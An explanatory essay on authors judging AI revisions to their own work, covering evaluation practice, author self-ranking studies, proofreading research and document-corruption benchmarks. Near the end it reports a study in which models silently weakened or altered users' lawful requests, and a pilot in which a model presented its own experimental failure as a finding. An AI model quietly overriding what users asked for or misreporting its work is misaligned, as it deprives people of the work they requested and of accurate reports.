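# When the author of a work is the only judge of an AI's revisions to it

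## What does it mean for an author to be the only judge of an AI's revisions?

Many experts now edit their work with an AI system. A doctor drafts a guideline, or a programmer builds a codebase, and a model suggests changes. Often the person who wrote the original decides alone which changes to keep. Such a person is an *author-judge*. The author is a natural choice because they are available and know the material, but this leaves nobody to catch the author's mistakes.

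Suppose a kidney specialist has a guideline to produce. The work goes like this:

1. The specialist writes the guideline.
2. An AI reads it and proposes *revisions*. A revision is a specific change to existing material that a person can accept or reject: a corrected dose, a shorter paragraph, the word "offer" in place of "consider".
3. The specialist goes through the revisions and accepts or rejects each one.
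4. The specialist publishes the result, or a developer turns the decisions into training data, or both.

Step 4 affects how many documents a bad decision can reach. If the specialist publishes, a bad revision stays in one document until a reader spots it. If a developer trains a model on the decisions, each revision becomes an example of what the model should or should not propose, so the specialist's mistake can appear in documents the specialist will never see.

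### Three jobs, one person

Writing something, setting the standard for it and applying that standard are separate jobs, and institutions often give them to different people. A researcher writes a paper, a journal's editors decide what kind of paper they want, and referees judge whether the paper meets that standard. On a large software project, one programmer writes the code and another reviews it, and both follow rules agreed on earlier.

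In the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can do paid freelance work, different people produce the reference work and judge the AI's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a paid professional completes each project, and human evaluators then compare the AI's version with the professional's. The AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. The professional's taste affects the reference version, but the evaluators decide whether the AI has matched it.

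An author who is the only judge writes the work, sets the standard for revisions, and applies it. Having written the work, the author remembers what each sentence was supposed to mean and has some pride at stake. Journals and auditors have conflict-of-interest rules for stakes of this kind. Because the author both sets and applies the standard, the author may never write it down. An editor can overrule a referee who rejects a paper for a silly reason. But when the author rejects a revision because it "doesn't sound right", an onlooker can't tell, and the author may not know, whether it failed a standard the author already held or one invented a moment ago.

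An author who is the only judge of a revision can be mistaken about it only if some standard exists apart from the author's verdict, even if that standard is just what the author would conclude after a week's thought and a look at the evidence. If a good revision is simply one that the author likes, the author can never be wrong. For some material that is close to the truth, since nobody is better placed than a novelist to say what tone the novelist wanted. But a wrong dose in a clinical guideline harms patients whatever its author thinks of it, so the author can be wrong to approve it. Most real documents contain both sorts of question, sometimes in the same sentence.

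### How this differs from checking one's own work

When an author is the only judge of an AI's revisions to their work, the arrangement can look like self-review, as when a student marks their own exam. The usual worry about self-review is that it biases judgment in one direction, toward leniency, so the remedy is to be stricter.

An author who judges an AI's revisions is judging someone else's changes to their own work, so favoring their own writing means being too hard on the AI. A specialist who wrote a treatment guideline, for example, may reject a correction that a colleague would have welcomed, simply because it changes the original wording. The specialist may also accept a change they should reject, because a language model can match the vocabulary and rhythm of the surrounding text so that its new sentence reads like the specialist's own. If the model replaces "consider" with "offer",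 which marks a stronger recommendation in many guidelines, a specialist skimming for style could mistake the change for polish and accept it. The guideline would then recommend a treatment more firmly than the evidence supports.

Telling an author who is the only judge to be stricter leads them to accept fewer bad revisions but reject more good ones. Telling them to be more open-minded has the opposite effect. The same person can easily make both errors in an afternoon, resisting a good change to a favourite paragraph and then approving forty small edits to a table with little scrutiny.

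### Two judges with the same log

A judge makes a *false acceptance* by accepting a revision that makes the material worse, and a *false rejection* by rejecting one that would have improved it. Many revisions make no real difference, and those count as neither. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all proposed revisions that the judge accepts. An editing tool can compute the acceptance rate from its own records, but it can't count false acceptances or false rejections, because that requires knowing which revisions were good.

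The acceptance rate can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. An AI proposes 200 revisions to a clinical guideline, of which 150 are good and 50 are harmful. Two judges review them without knowing which are which.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good revisions accepted | 135 | 123 |
| Good revisions rejected (false rejections) | 15 | 27 |
| Harmful revisions accepted (false acceptances) | 20 | 32 |
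| Harmful revisions rejected | 30 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 155 | 155 |
| Acceptance rate | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Harmful share of accepted revisions | 13% | 21% |

B accepts 12 more harmful revisions than A and rejects 12 more good ones. Both differences make the guideline worse, but they cancel out in the total number of accepted revisions. Anyone who looks only at the totals will therefore think that the judges are equally good, or at least equally strict.

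A and B are not freak cases, either. Write *r* for the share of good revisions that a judge wrongly rejects, and *a* for the share of harmful ones that the judge wrongly accepts. A judge who accepts 155 revisions must satisfy

150(1 − *r*) + 50*a* = 155, which simplifies to *a* = 0.1 + 3*r*.

That is one equation with two unknowns, so many different judges fit it. The best accepts every good revision and only 5 harmful ones, so 3% of the accepted changes are harmful. The worst accepts all 50 harmful revisions and only 105 good ones, so 32% are harmful. A computer that accepted 155 of the 200 revisions at random would also fit, and on average about 39 of those it accepted, or 25%, would be harmful. Judge B, at 21%, does only slightly better than random.

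Is B's review worth having at all? That depends on how bad a harmful revision is. Suppose each good revision adds one unit of value to the guideline and each harmful one subtracts *k* units. Accepting everything unread gives 150 − 50*k*. B's review gives 123 − 32*k*, which is larger only if *k* is above 1.5. So if harm and benefit are about the same size, B would have done better to click "accept all" and go home. (A's review beats "accept all" as soon as *k* passes 0.5.)

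In medicine *k* is probably well above 1.5, since one wrong dose can do more harm than many tidier paragraphs do good. But if *k* is large, leaving the guideline alone may be better than revising it. B's accepted revisions improve on the original only if *k* is below about 3.8, while A's do so up to 6.75. If a harmful revision does five times as much damage as a good one does good, A's session improves the guideline and B's makes it worse, even though their logs match.

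A developer who used these decisions as training data would get 35 wrong labels out of 200 from A and 59 from B.

In a real office, nobody has the answer key assumed in the example. A second qualified person could review the same revisions, or a tester could insert changes whose quality the tester already knows. Without a check like these, the author-judge's record is just 155 acceptances and 45 rejections, which is equally consistent with Judge A and Judge B.

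### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The best-documented cases of an expert judging an AI on the expert's own material involve whole tasks, not revisions. One is Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) names Anson Ho as the researcher who ran the test. In February 2026 Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, leaning heavily towards his own work, and tried to get AI agents to do them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Ho set the standard, which was whether he would want to use the output in practice, and judged that the agents did not meet it on any of the three tasks.

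Two of the tasks left him little room for personal taste. One agent had to rebuild an interactive website for Epoch's economic model of automation, and many of the rebuilt site's predictions were far from the official site's. Another had to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack, and it made up the footnotes. Anyone with the originals could confirm these failures.

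Only the remaining task resembles an author-judge's. Ho asked the model Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already written and published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey data and some earlier newsletters as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The next version had graphs and links but also new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch.

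A stranger could check some of Ho's complaints, such as that survey questions were missing or that a paragraph explaining one of the forecasters' errors had nothing to back it up. But a stranger could not check whether the prose was "stilted" or whether Claude had explained terms to Ho's liking. Ho calls this kind of evaluation subjective, and he counts the model's thin knowledge of his writing preferences among the things holding it back. He defends the approach by arguing that real work is messier than benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, which have to stick to clean tasks with clear endings so that people can run them quickly and often. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's large benchmark of realistic job tasks. By February GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, yet the effect of AI on the economy was still muted.

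That is a fair argument for asking the person who would have to use the work. But when a model matches experts on GDPval and then fails to satisfy Ho, the reason could be that Ho's tasks are harder or that Ho is harder to satisfy, and we can't tell which from one judge's verdicts.

The standard also shifts a little. In one place, the article has to be good enough for Ho to use. Later, the question is when an AI will write one that he will "really like". His forecast, a 5% chance by the end of 2026, is for an AI that writes these posts better than he does, which is a much higher standard than the first. This is an easy slip to make in a newsletter, and it matters little there. But it is what one would expect when the same person sets and applies the standard, and no colleague has the job of asking which version he is using.

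The case applies only partly to revisions. Ho was judging a fresh draft, so he had no sentences of his own to defend. He also faced something close to a single yes-or-no decision. If Claude had proposed 200 separate changes to Ho's article, he could have kept the useful ones and dropped the rest.

Epoch later expanded Ho's test into the Epoch Automation Reports. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham ran the first round in October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the context that a new employee would, and had one attempt per task with no human help. The tasks came directly from Epoch's work, and Epoch graded the results by hand against its own standards, according to Hong's staff page (Epoch AI, *Kelly Hong*).

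So the three jobs were still done within one organisation, but no longer by one person. The standard was now also written down as a rubric, a list of items for a grader to tick off. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues add that if a human had handed in work like this, every piece would have been sent back or rejected. They do not identify who graded each task, so it is unclear how often the grader had done that same task as part of their job.

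The faults they describe are of the same two kinds as Ho's. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models, which is an error by anyone's standard. In another task, Fable 5.1 designed a graphic that the graders found cluttered compared with an Epoch designer's simple chart. Most people would probably agree with the graders, but "cluttered" is partly a matter of house style, and Epoch did the grading.

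Epoch also chose which tasks to count. It dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense if the aim is to track what AI still can't do, but it means the 65% average leaves out a task that the AI usually did well. Ho also looked for tasks that he expected to be fairly hard for AI. An author who judges an AI's revisions can similarly affect the result by choosing which chapters to show it.

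In the next round, in November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were then the top two models on Epoch's own index of general capability. Epoch had again supplied both the tasks and the standard, so it would take an outside grader to find out whether Epoch is simply hard to please.

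## What does the author know that no other judge does?

An outside grader would know less about Epoch's work than the people who do it. Any judge who replaces the author has the same disadvantage, because some of what the author knows is not in the document.

Suppose the kidney specialist's guideline tells doctors to repeat a urine test after two weeks, and an AI proposes one week, citing a recent trial. The specialist remembers that the test is meant to catch a slow side effect of one drug. An early draft said one week, but the specialist changed it after a colleague pointed out that many patients would not come back so soon. The specialist also knows that the rural clinics using the guideline send their samples away and wait nine days for a result. A *fresh judge*, meaning a qualified person or a model that did not write the original, would probably accept the change because it looks sensible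 and has a citation. Software maintainers have similar knowledge of their projects, which is one reason they turn down code that passes every automated test.

This advantage depends on the author's memory and on the facts not changing. If the clinics bought their own testing equipment last year, the reason for waiting two weeks no longer applies, and the specialist may be slow to notice. An author can also share the advantage by writing "two weeks because of the lab delay" in the margin. Another judge who reads that note can assess the AI's proposal nearly as well as the author can. So the case for having the author judge the revisions is strongest when the author's knowledge is hard to write down.

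### The benevolent dictator

People who test AI products make a similar argument for relying on one expert. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, as a "benevolent dictator" who listens to colleagues but makes the final decision on whether the product's output is good enough. Their advice draws on teaching more than 700 engineers and product managers.

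Husain and Shankar give mostly practical reasons for relying on a single expert. The team doesn't stall over conflicting verdicts, and everyone knows whose decision it is. To start with, the expert needs only half an hour to review 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. The expert also has a feel for the users that no written rubric fully captures, so Husain and Shankar warn against handing the job to outside labellers.

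Husain and Shankar allow exceptions. A large organisation, or one working across several fields or cultures, may need several judges, and should then measure how often they agree beyond chance. Outsiders can handle mechanical tasks, such as spotting a phone number, once an expert has worked out the rules. But if a team feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect that its product is meant to do too much.

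The advice is based on consulting and teaching experience and is offered as strong opinion about what usually works. In an earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain notes that experts who help shape an AI feel some ownership of it and are more likely to approve of it in the end. That helps a company get its product adopted, but it is a drawback when the aim is accurate judgment, because it gives the judge a stake in the verdict. Husain also tells developers in that guide that "what's important is that your principal domain expert is satisfied", a standard by which the expert can hardly be wrong.

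Having one judge removes disagreement between judges, but that judge can still be inconsistent. Husain (2025) reports in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* that Phillip Carter, the expert on a project at the software company Honeycomb, noticed while grading that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases.

Above all, the advice assumes that the expert did not write the material. The psychologist reads a chatbot's replies to strangers and has no sentences of their own to protect. Husain's field guide recommends that experts write the AI's instructions themselves instead of telling engineers what they want, so these experts are partly grading their own instructions. But they are still judging text the AI wrote from scratch, whereas an author judging revisions decides whether the AI's words should replace their own.

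### Experts on a working team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study in 2025 of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The three developers, who were not experts on teaching, used online guides to draft criteria for grading the chatbot. They found the criteria too generic and held three workshops in which pairs of teaching consultants revised them. One developer estimated that the experts could raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to about nine.

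Next the team asked experts to grade the chatbot's conversations. The experts had to read each conversation in full, work out which criteria applied, and give a rating with a reason. The team had set out to rely on experts, but this proved so tedious that the developers took over, believing that the workshops had taught them how an expert would grade. Husain's guide calls having developers stand in for experts "a recipe for disaster". The developers also had a language model apply the criteria, and adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, but its scores still shifted when they changed the wording.

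The consultants also supplied examples of good advice by typing replies to a program that played a lecturer with a problem. Some felt that these short replies left out the deeper reasoning behind their advice. One consultant could manage only two or three conversations in one sitting.

The study covered one team at one university and ended before the chatbot went into use, so it can't show whether the shortcuts did any damage. But it does offer a practical argument for having the author judge. Each time the experts passed on their knowledge, as criteria or as sample replies, they left out some of their reasoning. An author who judges in person doesn't have to pass that knowledge on. The author has also already read the material and probably cares more than a hired consultant about how it turns out, though 200 revisions would still be tedious to read.

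### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors have reasons that others lack, but that alone does not show that they are better at telling good work from bad. Large AI conferences are a convenient place to test whether they are, because one researcher often submits several papers at once and reviewers score them all.

Su (2022), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed a way to use what authors know, called the *Isotonic Mechanism* ("isotonic" means order-preserving). It has three steps:

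1. The author ranks their own submissions from best to worst.
2. Reviewers score each paper as usual.
3. A program changes the scores as little as possible so that they fit the author's ranking.

"As little as possible" means the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose an author ranks paper A above B above C, and the reviewers give them 5, 6 and 4. The program looks for new scores *a*, *b* and *c* that minimise

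(*a* − 5)² + (*b* − 6)² + (*c* − 4)², subject to *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c*.

The reviewers preferred B to A, but the author ranks A above B. Swapping the two scores would satisfy the author's ranking, with squared changes that add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Raising A to 6 would lower that sum to 1. Moving both papers to 5.5 gives the smallest sum, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. C is already last and stays at 4, so the adjusted scores leave A and B tied at 5.5.

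The scores add up to 15 before and after, and this method always preserves the total. An author can shift points from one paper to another but can't create any, so claiming that every paper is excellent gains the author nothing.

Su proved that authors do best by ranking their own papers honestly if certain conditions hold. One is that each extra point in a paper's score is worth at least as much to the author as the point before it. A false ranking tends to pull the scores of a strong paper and a weak one towards their average, which hurts an author who gains most from very high scores.

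### What authors' rankings predicted

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tried this at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Just after the submission deadline, they surveyed the authors, promising that the answers would not affect any decision. They received rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors.

They then picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the rankings, and checked how well it predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.57 to about 2, or by 19% to 23% depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. It reduced the mean absolute error by 11% to 13%.

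Some of that improvement could occur even if authors knew nothing. If a coin toss determines the ranking of two equally good papers, the ranking contradicts the review scores half the time, and the program then replaces both scores with their average. Averaging cancels some of the reviewers' random error, so if their errors are independent and equally large, the expected squared error against the papers' true quality falls by a quarter overall. If one paper is much better than the other, a coin-toss ranking does harm. The size of the error reduction is therefore a poor guide to how much authors know.

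On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave authors' top-ranked papers an average of 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. The gap is small, but with this many authors it is very unlikely to be due to chance. ICML selected 4.5% of the top-ranked papers for a talk and 2.2% of the bottom-ranked ones. Six papers won the conference's main award. Authors had ranked three of them, and all three were first on an author's list.

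Still, this measures how well authors agree with reviewers. If authors know something that reviewers don't, it should show up in some other measure. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked citations to 1,527 of the ranked papers for 16 months and compared each author's highest-placed paper with their lowest, first by the author's own ranking and then by review score.

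| Average citations | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| By final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The authors' rankings separated the papers better than the reviewers' scores did, most clearly among the rejected ones. The most-cited paper of all, with 979 citations, had a final score of 5, lower than its authors' other submissions, even though they had ranked it first.

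Citations are a rough measure of quality, and authors can influence them. A researcher may give more talks about a favourite paper or build more work on it, which helps their own prediction come true. Su and colleagues found that the pattern held after they accounted for self-citations and for how early each paper appeared online, which partly addresses this problem.

### Would authors stay honest if it counted?

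The conference did not use the rankings to make decisions in 2023, and only 59% of the authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it did. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), a response to the experiment, warns that some authors would game the system and objects that authors with only one paper get no benefit.

*Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses these points and similar ones from other critics. A professor might rank a student's paper higher than it deserves just before the student looks for a job. Several critics also worry about authors who want as many acceptances as possible. Suppose a conference accepts every paper scoring at least 6, and an author has a strong paper with an 8 and a weak one with a 5. If the author ranks them honestly, the scores stay the same and only the strong paper gets in. If the author claims the weak paper is better, the program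 changes both scores to 6.5 and both papers get in. Su's proof does not cover this author, who gains nothing from points above the cut-off.

Su and colleagues accept this concern. They propose using the adjusted scores mainly to show senior reviewers which papers deserve another look, since this gives authors less reason to lie than using the scores to accept papers automatically. To make the method fairer, they tried splitting long lists of papers into blocks by topic and adjusting the scores within each block. This spread the benefit more evenly and still cut the squared error by about 21%.

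ICML adopted self-ranking in 2026 to identify low-quality reviews. In May, Su and colleagues wrote that a randomised experiment was under way there and that they expected to report findings later that year. No results seem to have appeared by early December, so it remains unclear how honestly authors rank when the ranking has consequences. An author-judge's verdicts always have consequences, so the 2023 results are something like a best case.

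### Seventy per cent sure

Authors seem much worse at judging whether their paper is good enough. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, another large AI conference. They asked each author for the probability that the conference would accept their paper, and told them it had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

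Experience helped only a little. Rastogi and colleagues scored the predictions by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Authors whom the conference had invited to review averaged 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33. Both groups would have done better by giving every paper a 25% chance, roughly the acceptance rate, which would have scored about 0.19. Some may have exaggerated their chances in case their answers leaked, although the survey promised confidentiality.

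The survey also asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, it went against the author's ranking 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When two co-authors each ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time. If one paper in each pair really was better, one co-author was wrong in every disagreement, so the average co-author was wrong at least 16% of the time.

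Rastogi and colleagues argue that this undermines Su's proposal, which treats the author's ranking as a gold standard. They also suggest that papers may have no single true order of quality. The objection has force, but a ranking can be wrong fairly often and still improve very noisy scores. The warning is more direct for an author who judges revisions, because when a guideline has two authors, the choice of which one judges could change many of the verdicts. When it has only one, there is no second author whose disagreement would show this.

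### Comparing and measuring

Taken together, the surveys suggest that authors can give useful information about which of their works is better and still be poor judges of how good any of them is. The ICML survey asked about relative quality in a question similar to the NeurIPS one about acceptance. On average, authors put the chance that their bottom-ranked paper would score at least as well as their top-ranked one at 36.6%, and it did so for 42.2% of them. They were slightly overconfident in their rankings, but much less so than the NeurIPS authors were about acceptance, where the median forecast was 70% and about a quarter of papers were accepted.

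A simple model would explain the difference. Suppose an author overrates everything they write by *b* points. This bias cancels out when they compare two of their own papers, but not when they compare a paper with a conference's cut-off.

When an author-judge compares an original sentence with an AI's revision, only the original gets the extra *b*, because only it is the author's own work. The comparison is therefore not of the safe kind, and the revision has to be better by more than *b* before the author accepts it. This means we can learn little from the ICML results about the verdict that author-judges give most often. The results are more relevant when an author compares two AI revisions of the same passage, since neither is the author's work. Even then, applying them means extrapolating a long way, from whole papers that took months to write to single sentences.

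This also complicates some of the advice about benevolent dictators. Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail verdicts to scores from 1 to 5, because judges rarely agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4. That is sensible for a psychologist reading a chatbot's replies. But an author who passes or fails changes to their own text has to decide each time what is good enough, and the NeurIPS authors were bad at that. The kidney specialist could instead rank twenty proposed revisions from most to least useful. The ranking would draw on what the specialist knows about the clinics and the abandoned drafts, but someone else might have to decide how many of the revisions to accept.

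## Does an author notice what an AI has changed?

The kidney specialist has to see what each of the twenty revisions does before ranking them or accepting any. Knowing about the rural clinics doesn't help the specialist judge a change they haven't noticed. Software can mark the words that changed, but the specialist still has to see how the new words affect the guideline.

Psychologists have been testing since the 1980s whether, as writers often say, nobody can proofread their own work, and the results are mixed. If it is true, an author judging an AI's revisions starts at a disadvantage.

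### Proofreading one's own writing

The usual explanation for the saying is that people read partly by expectation. A reader predicts the next word from context and, if the word on the page is close to the predicted one, may take in the predicted word instead. This habit is sensible, because an odd word is usually a slip and the reader is better off with what the writer meant. The explanation also fits the finding that readers catch errors more reliably in words that are hard to guess from context. An author can predict their own sentences better than anyone else can, so they should miss the most errors.

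In 1993 two psychologists tested how well people proofread their own writing. They gave people 30 minutes to write an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, some proofread their own essay, some proofread another person's essay after first seeing a clean copy, and some proofread another person's essay without having seen it before. A typical error was "student like" for "student life". People proofreading their own essays caught about 20% fewer errors than those who had first seen a clean copy of someone else's. They also did worse than those who had no preview, even though a preview helped. Familiarity with a text therefore seemed to help only up to a point, which people had passed by writing the essay themselves.

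The authors' disadvantage faded when the gap was two weeks instead of twenty minutes. That suggests the trouble was extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself, and it is why waiting is a popular remedy. But each condition had only ten people, so a couple of careless readers could have changed the result.

In other experiments, familiarity helped. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, had people look for errors in familiar and new passages, and they found errors faster and more accurately in the familiar ones. A further experiment suggested that people were still taking in the meaning of the familiar passages, rather than only scanning for odd-looking words. They were doing so more efficiently, which presumably left them more attention for the errors.

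These people were not proofreading their own writing, which may be different. In experiments published in 2005, typing out a passage made people faster and more accurate at proofreading. Using its contents to write their own essay made people faster but no more accurate, which looks like a mild version of the 1993 result. In 2022, another group tested for the authors' disadvantage in two experiments that also tracked eye movements, and found no significant effect.

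In the experiment closest to an author-judge's situation, from 2009, a computer program replaced small grammatical words in passages with other real words, so that an ordinary spell-checker would miss the change. Each person then proofread a passage of their own and one by somebody else. The results favoured the idea that authors notice these errors more easily in their own passage, because they recognise that the words aren't theirs, over the idea that they miss more because they read what they expect to see. The results also suggested that changing the look of the page, a common tip for proofreading your own work, can make errors introduced by others harder to notice, because it makes the text less familiar.

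So the evidence supports little of the popular belief. Someone who has just finished writing may miss slips they would have caught in another person's essay, but the evidence for even this is one small experiment that later researchers could not clearly reproduce. Other readers can be unreliable too. In one college writing course, students found only about a tenth of the errors in their classmates' drafts, and about a quarter of the errors they reported were not errors.

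This is fairly encouraging for an author checking an AI's revisions, who is looking for somebody else's changes, often in a text that is months old. But the errors in these experiments could be spotted from the text alone. A careful reader can see that "student like" is not English without knowing anything about student life. When an AI replaces "consider" with "offer", the new sentence is still good English. To notice the problem, the specialist has to remember how strong the evidence was, and none of the proofreading experiments tested that.

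### How much damage is there to notice?

An AI can also make changes that nobody asked for, and an author who has asked for a tidier table may not think to check the doses in it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document, from recipes and subtitles to crystallography files.

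Their method doesn't need an answer key. They give a model an editing instruction, and then, in a separate session, a second instruction that should undo the first. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges those files back together in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. A program written for each kind of document measures the difference. For a recipe, the score doesn't drop if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but it drops a lot if it becomes 800 g.

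Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips together, which makes twenty edits. A score of 100 means that everything survived.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The documents mostly deteriorated through occasional large losses, though these averages make the decline look gradual. In many rounds the document came back almost perfect, and then in one round it lost 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of all the damage.

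That pattern makes spot checks unreliable. Suppose one of the ten round trips ruins part of a document. A specialist who checks three of them at random has a 30% chance of checking that one. Checking the early work, then checking less if it looks good, is even less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 38% of its runs, but only 6.5% of runs had one in the first round trip. So about five in six of the runs with a critical failure had none in the first round trip.

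Weaker models did damage mostly by losing content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. For example, a weaker model might drop three rows from a table, while a stronger one might keep every row but get a figure wrong. The wrong figure is surely harder to spot by looking.

Python code was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 completed all twenty edits with essentially no loss, so an author has less reason to worry about losses in a Python codebase than in a guideline. Models generally did better on code and highly structured material than on prose. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

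Laban and the other researchers work at Microsoft, which later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps. The researchers also gave the models tools, such as the ability to run code, and the scores got slightly worse, but their setup was much simpler than a commercial product with checks built in. They did not measure whether the model completed the task or whether a user would have been satisfied. Microsoft puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over twenty edits, and at less than 1% for Python.

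When the author is the judge, the most important limitation of DELEGATE-52 is that no author looked at the documents between edits. It therefore measures how much there would be to notice but doesn't show how much an author would catch. It probably also overstates the damage in an ordinary session of revisions, because many of its tasks reorganise a whole document. GPT-5.2, the model that Laban and colleagues examined on this point, did much worse at splitting, merging and sorting into categories than at small local changes.

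### Newer models

Models have been improving quickly at this. GPT-4o scored 14.7 on DELEGATE-52 after twenty edits, and GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later, scored 71.5. As of early December, there seem to be no scores for the models of late 2026, which may well do better still.

Other recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tested three AI systems on edits to Office files, checking whether the rest of the file stayed intact. Codex, one of the three, passed all ten easy tasks with Word documents but only 12 of 20 with spreadsheets. None of the systems passed any of the hard tasks under the strict standard, although they delivered files with a valid structure. An author who receives a valid file has no obvious reason to suspect that something in it is broken.

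*WordEval* (2026) tested eight systems on Word documents. Many had trouble with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several. The documents were artificial, built to isolate particular features of Word, so the scores don't measure how often these systems would damage a real guideline.

A model may also change something on purpose and not mention it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 current models 145 lawful workplace orders each, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered what the user had asked for without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. The gap was widest in legal, HR, healthcare and financial work, where the two Claude models did it in 65% to 71% of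 cases.

AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes and, in about three-quarters of cases, got an admission that it had put its own judgment in place of the user's. Asking therefore often reveals a substitution, but the user has to suspect one first. Most of the requests were for new text, and the rates could be quite different when a model edits an existing document. AlShikh also co-founded Writer, which sells competing models, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

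### Asking for light edits only

The specialist might try to avoid these problems by asking the AI to fix only the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft and the student had then revised it, so the researchers could compare the AI's revision of each essay with a human one.

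Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with various instructions, including to make a general revision, to make minimal edits, and to correct the grammar without changing the content. They then used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and looked at how far each revision's numbers were from the original draft's.

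The students' own revisions changed their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models changed them more and mostly in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models also used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, whereas the students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

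In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's reasoning. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. The edited version says "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also drops the "perhaps" and keeps the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows. A student would surely catch this by rereading the sentence slowly, but might not do so after asking for grammar corrections and getting back a page of tidy prose.

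The models could see the expert's comments, some of which were about content, so a model that changed the content may sometimes have been following the expert instead of the instruction. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the models shifted the essays more without the comments than with them. The comparison shows that a request for light edits does not guarantee light edits, at least from these fairly small models. A more basic limit is that the students never saw the AI's versions, so the comparison can't show whether they would have noticed the changes.

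### Does it still sound like the author?

People notice some of what an AI does to their writing. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers found theirs. They were about as satisfied with the result, though, so they seem to have noticed the loss and accepted it.

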